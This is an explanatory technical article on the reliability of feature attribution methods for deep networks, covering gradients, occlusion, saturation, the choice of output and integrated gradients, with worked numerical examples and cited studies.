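# Reliability of gradient-based attribution methods for feature importance in deep networks

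## What an importance score measures and the two main ways to compute one

A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into one or more output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on millions or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and reading the weights does not reveal which parts of an input mattered to an output. Feature attribution methods estimate which parts mattered. For a given input and output, they produce an attribution, a list with one number per input feature, meant to show how much that feature mattered. For an image, researchers usually draw the list as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map.

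People want such scores for practical reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for a spurious feature behind a wrong prediction. US law also requires lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing a loan, and some researchers have proposed attribution methods for producing those reasons.

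Most methods are either gradient-based or perturbation-based. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. Perturbation-based methods change or remove features, run the network again and measure how the output changes.

### Sensitivity and contribution

"Importance" is ambiguous even for a model as simple as a weighted sum of two features, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It can mean sensitivity, the change in the output per unit change in the feature, which is the weight wᵢ. It can also mean contribution, the weight times the difference between the feature and a reference value, wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). The reference input b is called the baseline and stands for the absence of the features.

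The two readings can rank features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, model an investor's capital after ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts initially put into two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. If the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the final capital is $115,000. With a baseline of zero, the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper mistakenly prints $1,000). By contribution, the first matters about ten times as much.

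Changing the baseline can reverse the order again, even with the same model and input. If the baseline is an investor who had $99,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the contributions are $1,050 and $10,000. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the usual baselines for real networks, which include an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image.

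Writers in this field use terms inconsistently, so a score's formula is a safer guide to what it measures than its name. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores "local" and contribution scores "global", while other writers use "global" for importance across a whole dataset. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova use "saliency" for the effect of a word on a prediction and contrast it with sensitivity, but the first saliency maps for deep image classifiers showed gradients, which are sensitivities.

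### Scores from gradients

A deep network is not a weighted sum, so no single weight belongs to a feature. The gradient supplies a local substitute, once someone has chosen an output to differentiate. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit S_c. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

Each probability therefore depends on every logit. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of about 0.67. If the second logit falls from 1 to 0, that probability rises to about 0.79, even though the first class's logit is still 2.

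In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied gradient saliency maps to deep image classifiers. They noted that other researchers had already used a similar technique for Bayesian classification. They started from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near a given image, a linear function approximates the network, and its weights are the derivatives ∂S_c/∂xᵢ of the class score S_c with respect to each input value xᵢ. They took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot.

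This method is attractive because it needs little computation. One forward pass computes the logit, and one backward pass, the same procedure that training uses to adjust weights, gives the derivatives for all the features at once. A picture with a million pixels takes no more passes than one with a hundred. However, as Ancona and colleagues point out, taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

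Gradient times input multiplies each signed derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂S_c/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this is exactly the feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. In a deep network, it is an extrapolation that assumes the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way down to zero. Researchers first proposed the multiplication because it made the maps look sharper. Ancona and colleagues remark that it is unclear how much of that sharpness comes from the image itself, which is one of the factors in the product. A pixel with a value of zero scores zero regardless of how the network uses it.

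### Scores from occlusion

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion, which replaces a feature or patch with a fixed value and records the change in the output:

S_c(x) − S_c(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the occlusion method for image networks. They wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings, so they moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map (a grid of internal activations) in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering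 on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most, so the strongest internal signal was a poor guide to what the output depended on.

Occlusion requires many runs of the network, but no derivatives or access to its internals. Zeiler and Fergus's network took images of 224 by 224 pixels. Testing each pixel separately would take 50,176 forward passes, plus one for the intact image. Testing squares of 16 by 16 pixels instead reduces this to 196 plus one, but gives less detailed scores.

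Patch size also affects occlusion scores. When Ancona and colleagues occluded the same picture with squares of several sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares. Redundancy is one likely reason. Suppose that f = max(x₁, x₂) and both features equal 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, even though removing them together lowers the output.

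The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles such cases by considering every order in which the features could be added. A feature's Shapley value is the average, over all those orders, of the change in the output when that feature is added. For f = x₁x₂, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, x₁ adds nothing when it comes first, because x₂ is still zero, and adds 1 when it comes second. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are therefore ½ each, and they sum to the output of 1. Occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, which counts the same output twice. For the maximum, the Shapley values are again ½ each. An exact calculation can require an output for every subset of the features, or 2ᵈ outputs for d features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which have more than a million subsets.

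### A gradient is a very small perturbation

The two families are closer than they look. The derivative of S with respect to xᵢ is what remains of the ratio

[S(x with xᵢ + h) − S(x)] / h

as h shrinks to zero. A gradient is thus the result of a perturbation experiment with a vanishingly small change, reported per unit of change. Occlusion makes one large change, and always towards the baseline.

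Ancona and colleagues show that, with a baseline of zero, the occlusion score equals the feature's value times the average of its gradient as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the actual value. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path on which all the features move together. Two functions of a single variable show how much the results can differ.

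| Method | Score for feature i | Network passes | x² at x = 3 | min(x, 5) at x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward | 6 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward | 18 | 0 |
| Occlusion, zero baseline | S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) | 1 forward, plus 1 per feature or patch | 9 | 5 |

For x², the slope rises from 0 to 6 as x goes from 0 to 3. The average slope is 3, and multiplying it by the input of 3 gives 9, the same score as occlusion. Gradient times input uses the final slope of 6 for the whole distance and gives 18, which is twice as much. The last column comes from *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the inventors of IG on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog. They describe the gradient as a comparison with a baseline "too close" to the input. In this example the output has levelled off, which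 is called saturation, so a tiny change in x has no effect.

All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but they suit different purposes. The gradient gives sensitivities, which are what someone needs to fool a classifier while altering an image as little as possible. Finding out what the presence of a feature did to the output requires contributions. The choice stops mattering only when the network behaves like a linear model. Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow, nearly linear network that classified film reviews. Each word affected the output almost regardless of context, and all the contribution methods they compared gave nearly the same scores.

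### Faithful scores and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. When two methods disagree about a photograph of a dog, a map that highlights the dog may therefore be more plausible without being more faithful.

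An explanation can also help users make better decisions without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task.

They object to using human-provided correct answers as a yardstick for the same reason, and the objection applies to some of the early evidence for saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, a respectable result for a network trained without any boxes, though the winner's was 29.9%. This shows that gradients tend to be large on or near the objects that people had marked. But if a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight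 the water and score poorly on this test.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more testable definition, under which an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the observed effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. By this definition, the investment model's sensitivities are perfectly faithful for adding one dollar but badly wrong for withdrawing a whole investment. The definition also requires, as a condition of validity, that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Covering a dog's face with a grey square may not meet this condition. Simonyan and colleagues blanked out random parts of their training images, so their network would have been better prepared for occlusion than most.

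Even with a definition like this, faithfulness has no single measure. Shanklin and colleagues examined three common measures and showed that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change that the importance scores predict and the change that occurs. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure how far the model's score falls when words are removed. Sufficiency keeps only the words selected as important, so a small fall is good, whereas comprehensiveness removes those words, so a large fall is good.

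Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same words differently, as an invented example shows. A model gives the review "enjoyable, not bad" a positive score of 0.95. It gives "enjoyable" alone 0.90, "not" alone 0.40, "not bad" 0.80 and "enjoyable, bad" 0.50. "Enjoyable" is the more important word by sufficiency, because keeping only that word lowers the score by 0.05, compared with 0.55 for "not". "Not" is more important by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.45, compared with 0.15 for "enjoyable". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a measure must justify it by the intended use. Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies the model and loses something. They call instead for degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks and even between inputs.

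### Terms from reinforcement learning

Attribution also applies to networks that choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that observes the state of its environment, acts, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its policy maps observations to actions or action probabilities. The value function V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards under that policy, usually with later rewards discounted. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), as how much better an action is, on average, than one drawn from the policy. If turning left has a Q-value of 8, turning right has 12, and the policy picks each half the time, then V is 10 and the advantages are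 −2 and +2. Actor-critic methods train the policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates values or advantages. Each function has its own gradients. A pixel showing the score in a video game might strongly affect the critic's estimate of future reward without influencing the actor's choice between left and right.

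## Choosing the output to explain and checking whether it is flat

A gradient score is computed for a chosen output, and it is informative only if that output still changes near the input. Once the output has levelled off, the gradients can be close to zero even for the features that produced it. This problem, called saturation, affects any method that uses only the output's behaviour close to the input.

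A gradient map can be a poor guide to what a network's label depends on. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) ran a photograph of a reflex camera through GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which gave the correct label a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay above the camera or to its left. To test whether the network relied on these background areas, they blacked them out and ran the picture again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network did not need the background.

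### Flat functions of one and two features

The simplest case has one feature and a capped output, like the earlier example min(x, 5). Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z), a standard nonlinear step in deep networks, is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) uses this function to show how ReLU can hide a feature. The output equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, but occlusion gives 1 because x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5, the gradient is 1, and gradient times input and occlusion both give 0.5.

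Occlusion can also fail once there is a second feature. Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) build this function from a single ReLU in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so both derivatives are 0. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so occluding one feature at a time also gives each a score of 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0. A film review with two enthusiastic adjectives would behave this way if either one were enough for a positive label.

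Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because they average over both orders of adding the features, and whichever is added first gets all the credit. Occluding both features as one patch would also reveal the effect, but would not divide it between them.

### How softmax flattens a confident prediction

Classifiers have a further source of flatness in their last step. With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on the gap between the logits, g = S₁ − S₂:

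p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

The derivative of p with respect to g is p(1 − p). At a gap of 2, p is about 0.881 and the derivative is about 0.105. At a gap of 10, p is about 0.99995 and the derivative is about 0.000045, some 2,300 times smaller. By the chain rule, the gradient for each feature is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂g/∂xᵢ

A feature that moves the gap equally in two inputs can therefore score 2,300 times less in the input with the more confident prediction.

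The logarithm of the probability also flattens when the gap g is large. Its derivative with respect to g is 1 − p, which is about 0.119 at a gap of 2 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The logarithm does help with unlikely classes, because at a gap of −10 its derivative is almost 1, while the derivative of the probability is about 0.000045. Using the gap itself as the output avoids any flattening in this step.

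Near-certain predictions are common in language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *IG-Lens*, Duc Anh Nguyen (2026) traced how the probability of each token changed across the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, in a one-sentence answer naming the capital of Vietnam. For five of the eight tokens, the probability rose by 1.000, to three decimal places, between the baseline and the final layer. Their final probabilities were therefore at least 0.9995, so p(1 − p) was at most 0.0005.

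This shrinkage does little harm within a single heatmap. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so the ranking does not change, and software that rescales each map to full brightness hides the shrinkage. It does distort comparisons of score size between inputs and sums of gradients from several tokens, because it brings the scores for confident predictions close to zero.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, encountered this problem in a related task, tracing a language model's answers to training documents rather than to input features. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. Standard scores combine the log-probability gradients of all the tokens in a document. A token that states the fact may count for little, because the model has learned to predict it confidently and 1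 − p is close to zero. They switched to the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which equals the logit gap when there are two classes. In one test with a simple gradient-matching score, this raised the share of correct documents recovered from 0.01 to 0.35. Also limiting each document to its ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share to 1.00.

### Probability, log-probability, logit or logit gap

Each of the usual outputs suits a different question. The slopes in this table are for the two-class case and are derivatives with respect to S_c, the logit of the class being explained.

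| Output | Question | Slope at a gap of 2 | Slope at a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, P_c | What changed the model's confidence in class c? | 0.105 | 0.000045 |
| Log-probability, log P_c | What changed that confidence, in proportion to its size? | 0.119 | 0.000045 |
| Logit, S_c | What changed the raw score for c, whatever happened to the other classes? | 1 | 1 |
| Logit gap, S_c − S_d | What favoured c over one particular alternative, d? | 1 | 1 |

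The best argument for explaining the probability is that people see it and act on it. It also depends on every logit, which *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) counts in its favour. A single logit can mislead because it leaves out the other classes. Suppose a feature raises the logit of class c from 2 to 3 and that of its only rival from 0 to 3. The feature supports c if judged by the logit, but it lowers the probability of c from 0.88 to 0.50. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call such features "weak positive contributors" and point out that part of the object can get a negative score for this reason.

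Log-probabilities suit generated text because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Ordinary language model training also maximises them, so the code to differentiate them already exists.

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the logit rather than the probability, because a probability cannot rise above 1, which limits the total rise that can be divided among the features. Suppose the logit for a yes-or-no output is x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zero, where the probability is 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises to almost exactly 1 and x₁ gets the whole 0.5. If both features equal 100, each gets 0.25, so the score of x₁ halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles.

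Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so part of any single logit is arbitrary. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that adding the same quantity to every logit can change the attribution maps without changing any probability. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting the average contribution over all classes.

A logit gap also cancels the common quantity, and it fits a question people often have about a model's mistake, which is why it gave that answer instead of the right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used it to study errors by small language models, mostly from the Qwen3 family. They explained the gap between the wrong token and a correct alternative with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network by fixed rules. Finding a suitable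 alternative was difficult. Substituting it had to put the model back on course, and the gap had to be more than 1, partly because a change in numerical precision alone can shift logits by about 0.5. Only 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, had a suitable pair of tokens, and the scores were informative in only some of those.

For a plain gradient, switching between probability and log-probability changes only the scale, because ∂log P_c/∂xᵢ is ∂P_c/∂xᵢ divided by P_c. For methods that average gradients over several inputs, the divisor P_c varies from one input to the next, so the switch can also change the ranking of features. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Giang Nguyen, 2026) treats the choice of score as one of five choices that anyone explaining a language model has to specify. In its experiments with IG, mostly on OLMoE-1B-7B and 120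 questions, changing such choices one at a time reordered the features substantially.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) offers some evidence that attributions are more accurate for logits than for probabilities. Its tests use image classifiers with planted triggers, so the location of the decisive pixels is known, and both gradients and path-averaging methods located them better when applied to logits. For a confident classifier, or a reinforcement-learning policy that almost always picks the same action, the best default seems to be the gap between the logit of the chosen output and that of its closest alternative. The probability is still the right output to explain when its value matters, for example when a clinic acts only above a certain predicted risk.

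### Where trained networks level off

Avoiding softmax removes only one cause of flatness. Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, multiplied every pixel by a factor α between 0 (black) and 1 (the original), and plotted GoogLeNet's probability for its top class against α. All 30 curves flattened before α reached 1, most of them by about α = 0.2, so most images had nearly their final score at a fifth of their original brightness. Some curves flattened at probabilities well below 1. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers also flattened, so the problem began deep inside the network.

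GoogLeNet's saturation was surprising because saturated units were known to hamper training, yet the network was an accurate classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. If so, a better classifier need not have more informative gradients.

They saw the same pattern in a recurrent network that predicted the next word. When they scaled the vectors for the first ten words, the predicted probability varied and then flattened near α = 1. After "the shareholders claimed more", the network gave "than" a probability of 0.53, but the gradient score for "more" was −0.0009. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a biological target, the flat part covered only about the last tenth of the path.

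Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured where on the path the output rises. Their example is a photograph of a harvester and the network is Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Starting from a plain grey image, the "harvester" logit did most of its rising in the first third of the path and then stayed nearly constant. For three image classifiers, they also calculated the average value of α at which the logit of the correct class first passed a given share of its total rise:

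| Share of the total rise | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| 95% | 0.355 | 0.464 | 0.602 |
| 99% | 0.493 | 0.606 | 0.759 |

VGG-19 needed almost half the path to reach 90%, so saturation varies a good deal even between networks trained for the same task. The averages also count only the first time a logit reaches 90%, and it can overshoot and come back. In similar curves for single images, Walker and colleagues show a logit that climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows early flattening in Inception V4.

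Saturation is less of a problem in some tasks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, Shrikumar and colleagues found that IG did about as well as gradient times input, and inferred that saturation was uncommon there. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) varied saturation directly in recurrent networks with hand-set weights, and found that stronger saturation damaged gradient times input far more than IG.

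The evidence on newer architectures is thinner and mostly indirect. Cai and colleagues tested attribution methods on Swin-T, an image classifier that uses the transformer design also found in language models. IG picked out useful pixels no better than chance, although it had worked on the older ResNet-50. They suspect a long plateau in the output because IG and gradient times input performed similarly, but they did not plot the output along the path. They also suggest that opposing effects may have cancelled out. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that the gradient for one internal connection in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Neither result shows how often the outputs of today's large models are flat, so anyone who works with one has to check.

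### Steep gradients just past a threshold

A gradient can also make a feature look far more important than it is. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of f(x) = ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0. At x = 9.99, the output and the gradient are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives x a score of 10.01. This is about a thousand times its actual contribution of 0.01, which is the score occlusion gives. The missing −10 belongs to the constant inside the function, which does not appear on any heatmap because it is not a feature.

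The relative error shrinks as x moves further above the threshold. At x = 30, the output is 20 and gradient times input gives 30, which is 50% more. The gradient is correct as a sensitivity, since adding one unit to x adds one unit to the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues saw the effect in a network that detected motifs, short patterns where proteins bind, in simulated DNA. A good method would give more importance to stretches of DNA that matched a motif better. With gradient times input, the importance jumped at a certain quality of match and then hardly increased, so some weak matches scored almost as high as strong ones.

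### Scaling the input to find a plateau

A plot of the output along a path shows whether a particular input has either problem. Miglani and colleagues advise users of IG to make one, together with a plot of the gradients, and it is just as useful for someone who plans to use the plain gradient. Choose an output S and a baseline b, and form a series of inputs

x(α) = b + α(x − b)

for α = 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. With text, the scaling applies to the vectors that represent the tokens. Run the network forwards and backwards at each of the 21 points, and plot both S and the overall size of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared components). If S rises early and is level at α = 1, the input lies on a plateau. If S is still climbing steeply at the end after a long flat stretch, the input may have only just passed a threshold.

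The slope at the end of the curve equals Σᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ, with the gradients taken at the actual input, so it needs no extra computation. Dividing this slope by the total change, S(x) − S(b), gives a rough measure of how far to trust the gradients as contributions. The ratio is 1 for a linear model, 0 for both of the capped examples above, and about 1,000 for the threshold example at x = 10.01.

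Gradients can be large even where the curve is flat, because the curve's slope is a sum in which large positive and negative terms can cancel. In the harvester example, the gradient was largest while the logit was rising, but it stayed well above zero on the plateau. Adding 5(x₁ − x₂) to the two-feature example gives f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 5(x₁ − x₂). On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the new term is always zero and the curve is flat from α = 0.5, but the gradients at the end are 5 and −5. These gradients reflect real effects, since removing x₁ lowers the output by 5. In a trained network, such gradients may be noise, and occluding a few features is a quick way to check.

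The plot can also be flat even when features affect the output. Cai and colleagues give the example of (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output and both gradients are zero along the whole path, yet removing either feature raises the output to 1. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes paths that stay entirely on the inactive side of a ReLU, so the curve is flat although a slightly larger input would raise the output. If S(x) and S(b) are almost equal, the plot therefore gives little information, and another baseline is worth trying.

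Scaling all the features together may hide a plateau in one of them. With f = min(x₁, 1) + x₂ at (5, 5) and a baseline of zero, the output rises from 0 to 6 and the ratio is 5/6, so f looks nearly linear. But x₁ has a gradient of 0 even though it contributes 1 to the output. Scaling one feature or group at a time, with the rest left at their actual values, would reveal the plateau.

The baseline also affects the result, and the intermediate inputs between it and the original may be unlike anything in the training data. Dimming a photograph produces a darker photograph, and GoogLeNet was probably trained on some dark ones, but halving the values of a molecule's features produces an input that does not describe a molecule.

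If the probability is flat at the input but the logit gap is not, explaining the logit gap instead solves the problem without extra computation. If the gap is flat too, the cause lies earlier in the network, and the scores have to come from larger changes to the input, because a gradient at one point only measures the effect of very small ones.

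## Averaging gradients along a path from a baseline

A plain gradient is taken at a single point, so it misses any changes in the output before it levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), which averages gradients at many points from a baseline to the actual input. IG is still the most widely used method of its kind, according to Sarpong and Commey.

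### Dividing the change in output among the features

IG starts from the difference between the output at the input x and the output at the baseline b. On the straight path b + α(x − b), the output depends only on α. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, its total change is the integral of its slope:

S(x) − S(b) = ∫₀¹ (dS/dα) dα

By the chain rule, the slope at each point is a sum with one term per feature:

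dS/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Integrating each term separately gives each feature's score:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path. The scores add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness. This still holds despite the kinks in ReLU functions, as long as the path crosses the kinks and does not run along them.

The same derivation works for any smooth path from b to x, but a different path will usually divide the total differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight path because it is the simplest and always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values.

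### The calculation and the number of steps

A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose the output S, the baseline b and the number of steps m.
2. Divide the path into m equal pieces and take the midpoint of each, αₖ = (k − ½)/m for k = 1 to m.
3. Run the network forwards and backwards at each b + αₖ(x − b) to get the gradients.
4. Average the m gradients for each feature.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − bᵢ.
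6. Compare the sum of the scores with S(x) − S(b).

For the capped function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, four equal steps have midpoints at x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. Walker and colleagues report a score of 2 for this example, which is the result of ignoring the flat half of the path.

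IG also credits both features of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), where gradients and single-feature occlusion give each a score of zero. On the path from (0, 0), the sum x₁ + x₂ reaches the cap of 1 halfway. Each feature's gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each gets a score of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

The comparison in the last step shows whether m is large enough. For min(x, 5) at x = 8, the output changes by 5. One midpoint step gives a score of 8, two give 4 and ten give 4.8. If the output rises very early along the path, a coarse sum can miss the rise. For min(10x, 1) at x = 1, all four midpoints of a four-step sum lie on the plateau, so the score is 0 although the output rose by 1.

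Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend adding steps until the gap is small. A small gap does not guarantee that every score is accurate, because errors of opposite sign in different features cancel in the sum. A stricter test is to double m and check that the individual scores hardly change. Even 300 steps take much less computation than occluding every pixel of a photograph separately.

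Completeness makes it meaningful to add scores together. In one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of a network's prediction and all other pairs −3%. IG also helped them find a flaw in a related network. Several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs.

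### What a baseline leaves out

Every score depends on the baseline through the factor xᵢ − bᵢ. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero whatever their role in the prediction, as they do with gradient times input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a photograph of a killer whale in which IG does not highlight the animal's black parts. A baseline of any other constant colour likewise gives pixels of that colour a score of zero.

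Zero can also be a meaningful value, and the article gives the example of blood sugar. Suppose a model's risk score is ReLU(4 − x), where x is a patient's blood sugar in millimoles per litre. A reading of 0 would be fatal and gives a score of 4. IG attributes none of that score to blood sugar if the baseline is 0, but all of it if the baseline is 5, a normal reading.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. The first condition is not enough, because someone can alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until a classifier's score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions may then reflect the alteration. The usual choices for images all have drawbacks:

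| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Give every pixel the same value | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Give each pixel the allowed value farthest from its own | The baseline still contains much of the original image |
| Blurred copy | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little importance |
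| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random | Pixels that happen to match the noise score near zero |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the actual image | Same as for uniform noise, and weak noise leaves the object visible |
| Training image | Pick a random example | Its own contents affect the scores |

Averaging over many baselines reduces the accidents of any one random draw. Expected gradients does this efficiently by drawing a new baseline b from a distribution D and a new α between 0 and 1 for every gradient:

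EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ

The scores then add up to S(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Training images are a natural choice for D, since they are typical of the model's inputs. Convergence is slower because the sum has to cover both the path and the distribution.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared these options on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how fast the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so part of a baseline's success may come from representing missing pixels the same way the test does. When the test instead removed a box around the centre of each heatmap, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better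 than random scores. The article does not conclude that any one baseline is best.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what comparison one wants to make. For handwritten digits on a black background, they used black. For DNA, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled versions of the original sequence. Text is harder because there is no neutral word. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, but they acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid input.

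### Why the plateau still adds noise

IG recovers the contributions that a plain gradient misses, but it also includes the gradients from the plateau. To measure their effect, Miglani and colleagues split the path for each of 2,500 ImageNet images at the point where the logit first passed 90% of its total rise. The second part accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but its scores were larger than those from the first part. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, they were on average 2.5 times as large for Inception-v3, 1.8 times for ResNet-50 and 1.7 times for VGG-19. For Inception-v3, the full IG map was also more similar to the map from the second part (cosine similarity 0.88, where 1 means an identical pattern) than to the map from the first (0.63).

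Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions over all features, so errors in a single pixel's attribution may not cancel from one step of the path to the next. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues found in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) that gradients at different points on the path tend to point in similar directions, so small errors build up. More error accumulates when the model's output plateaus over a longer stretch of the path.

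If the output is a probability, softmax can shrink the gradients on the plateau. This flattening makes a plain gradient uninformative, but it can make IG less noisy. Miglani and colleagues caution that it helps only if the probability levels off close to 1.

### Cutting, bending or weighting the path

Miglani and colleagues' own remedy is to stop early. Their method, Left IG, has three steps:

1. Run the network along the path and find the first α at which the output passes 90% of its total change.
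2. Add up the gradients only as far as that point.
3. Multiply by xᵢ − bᵢ as usual.

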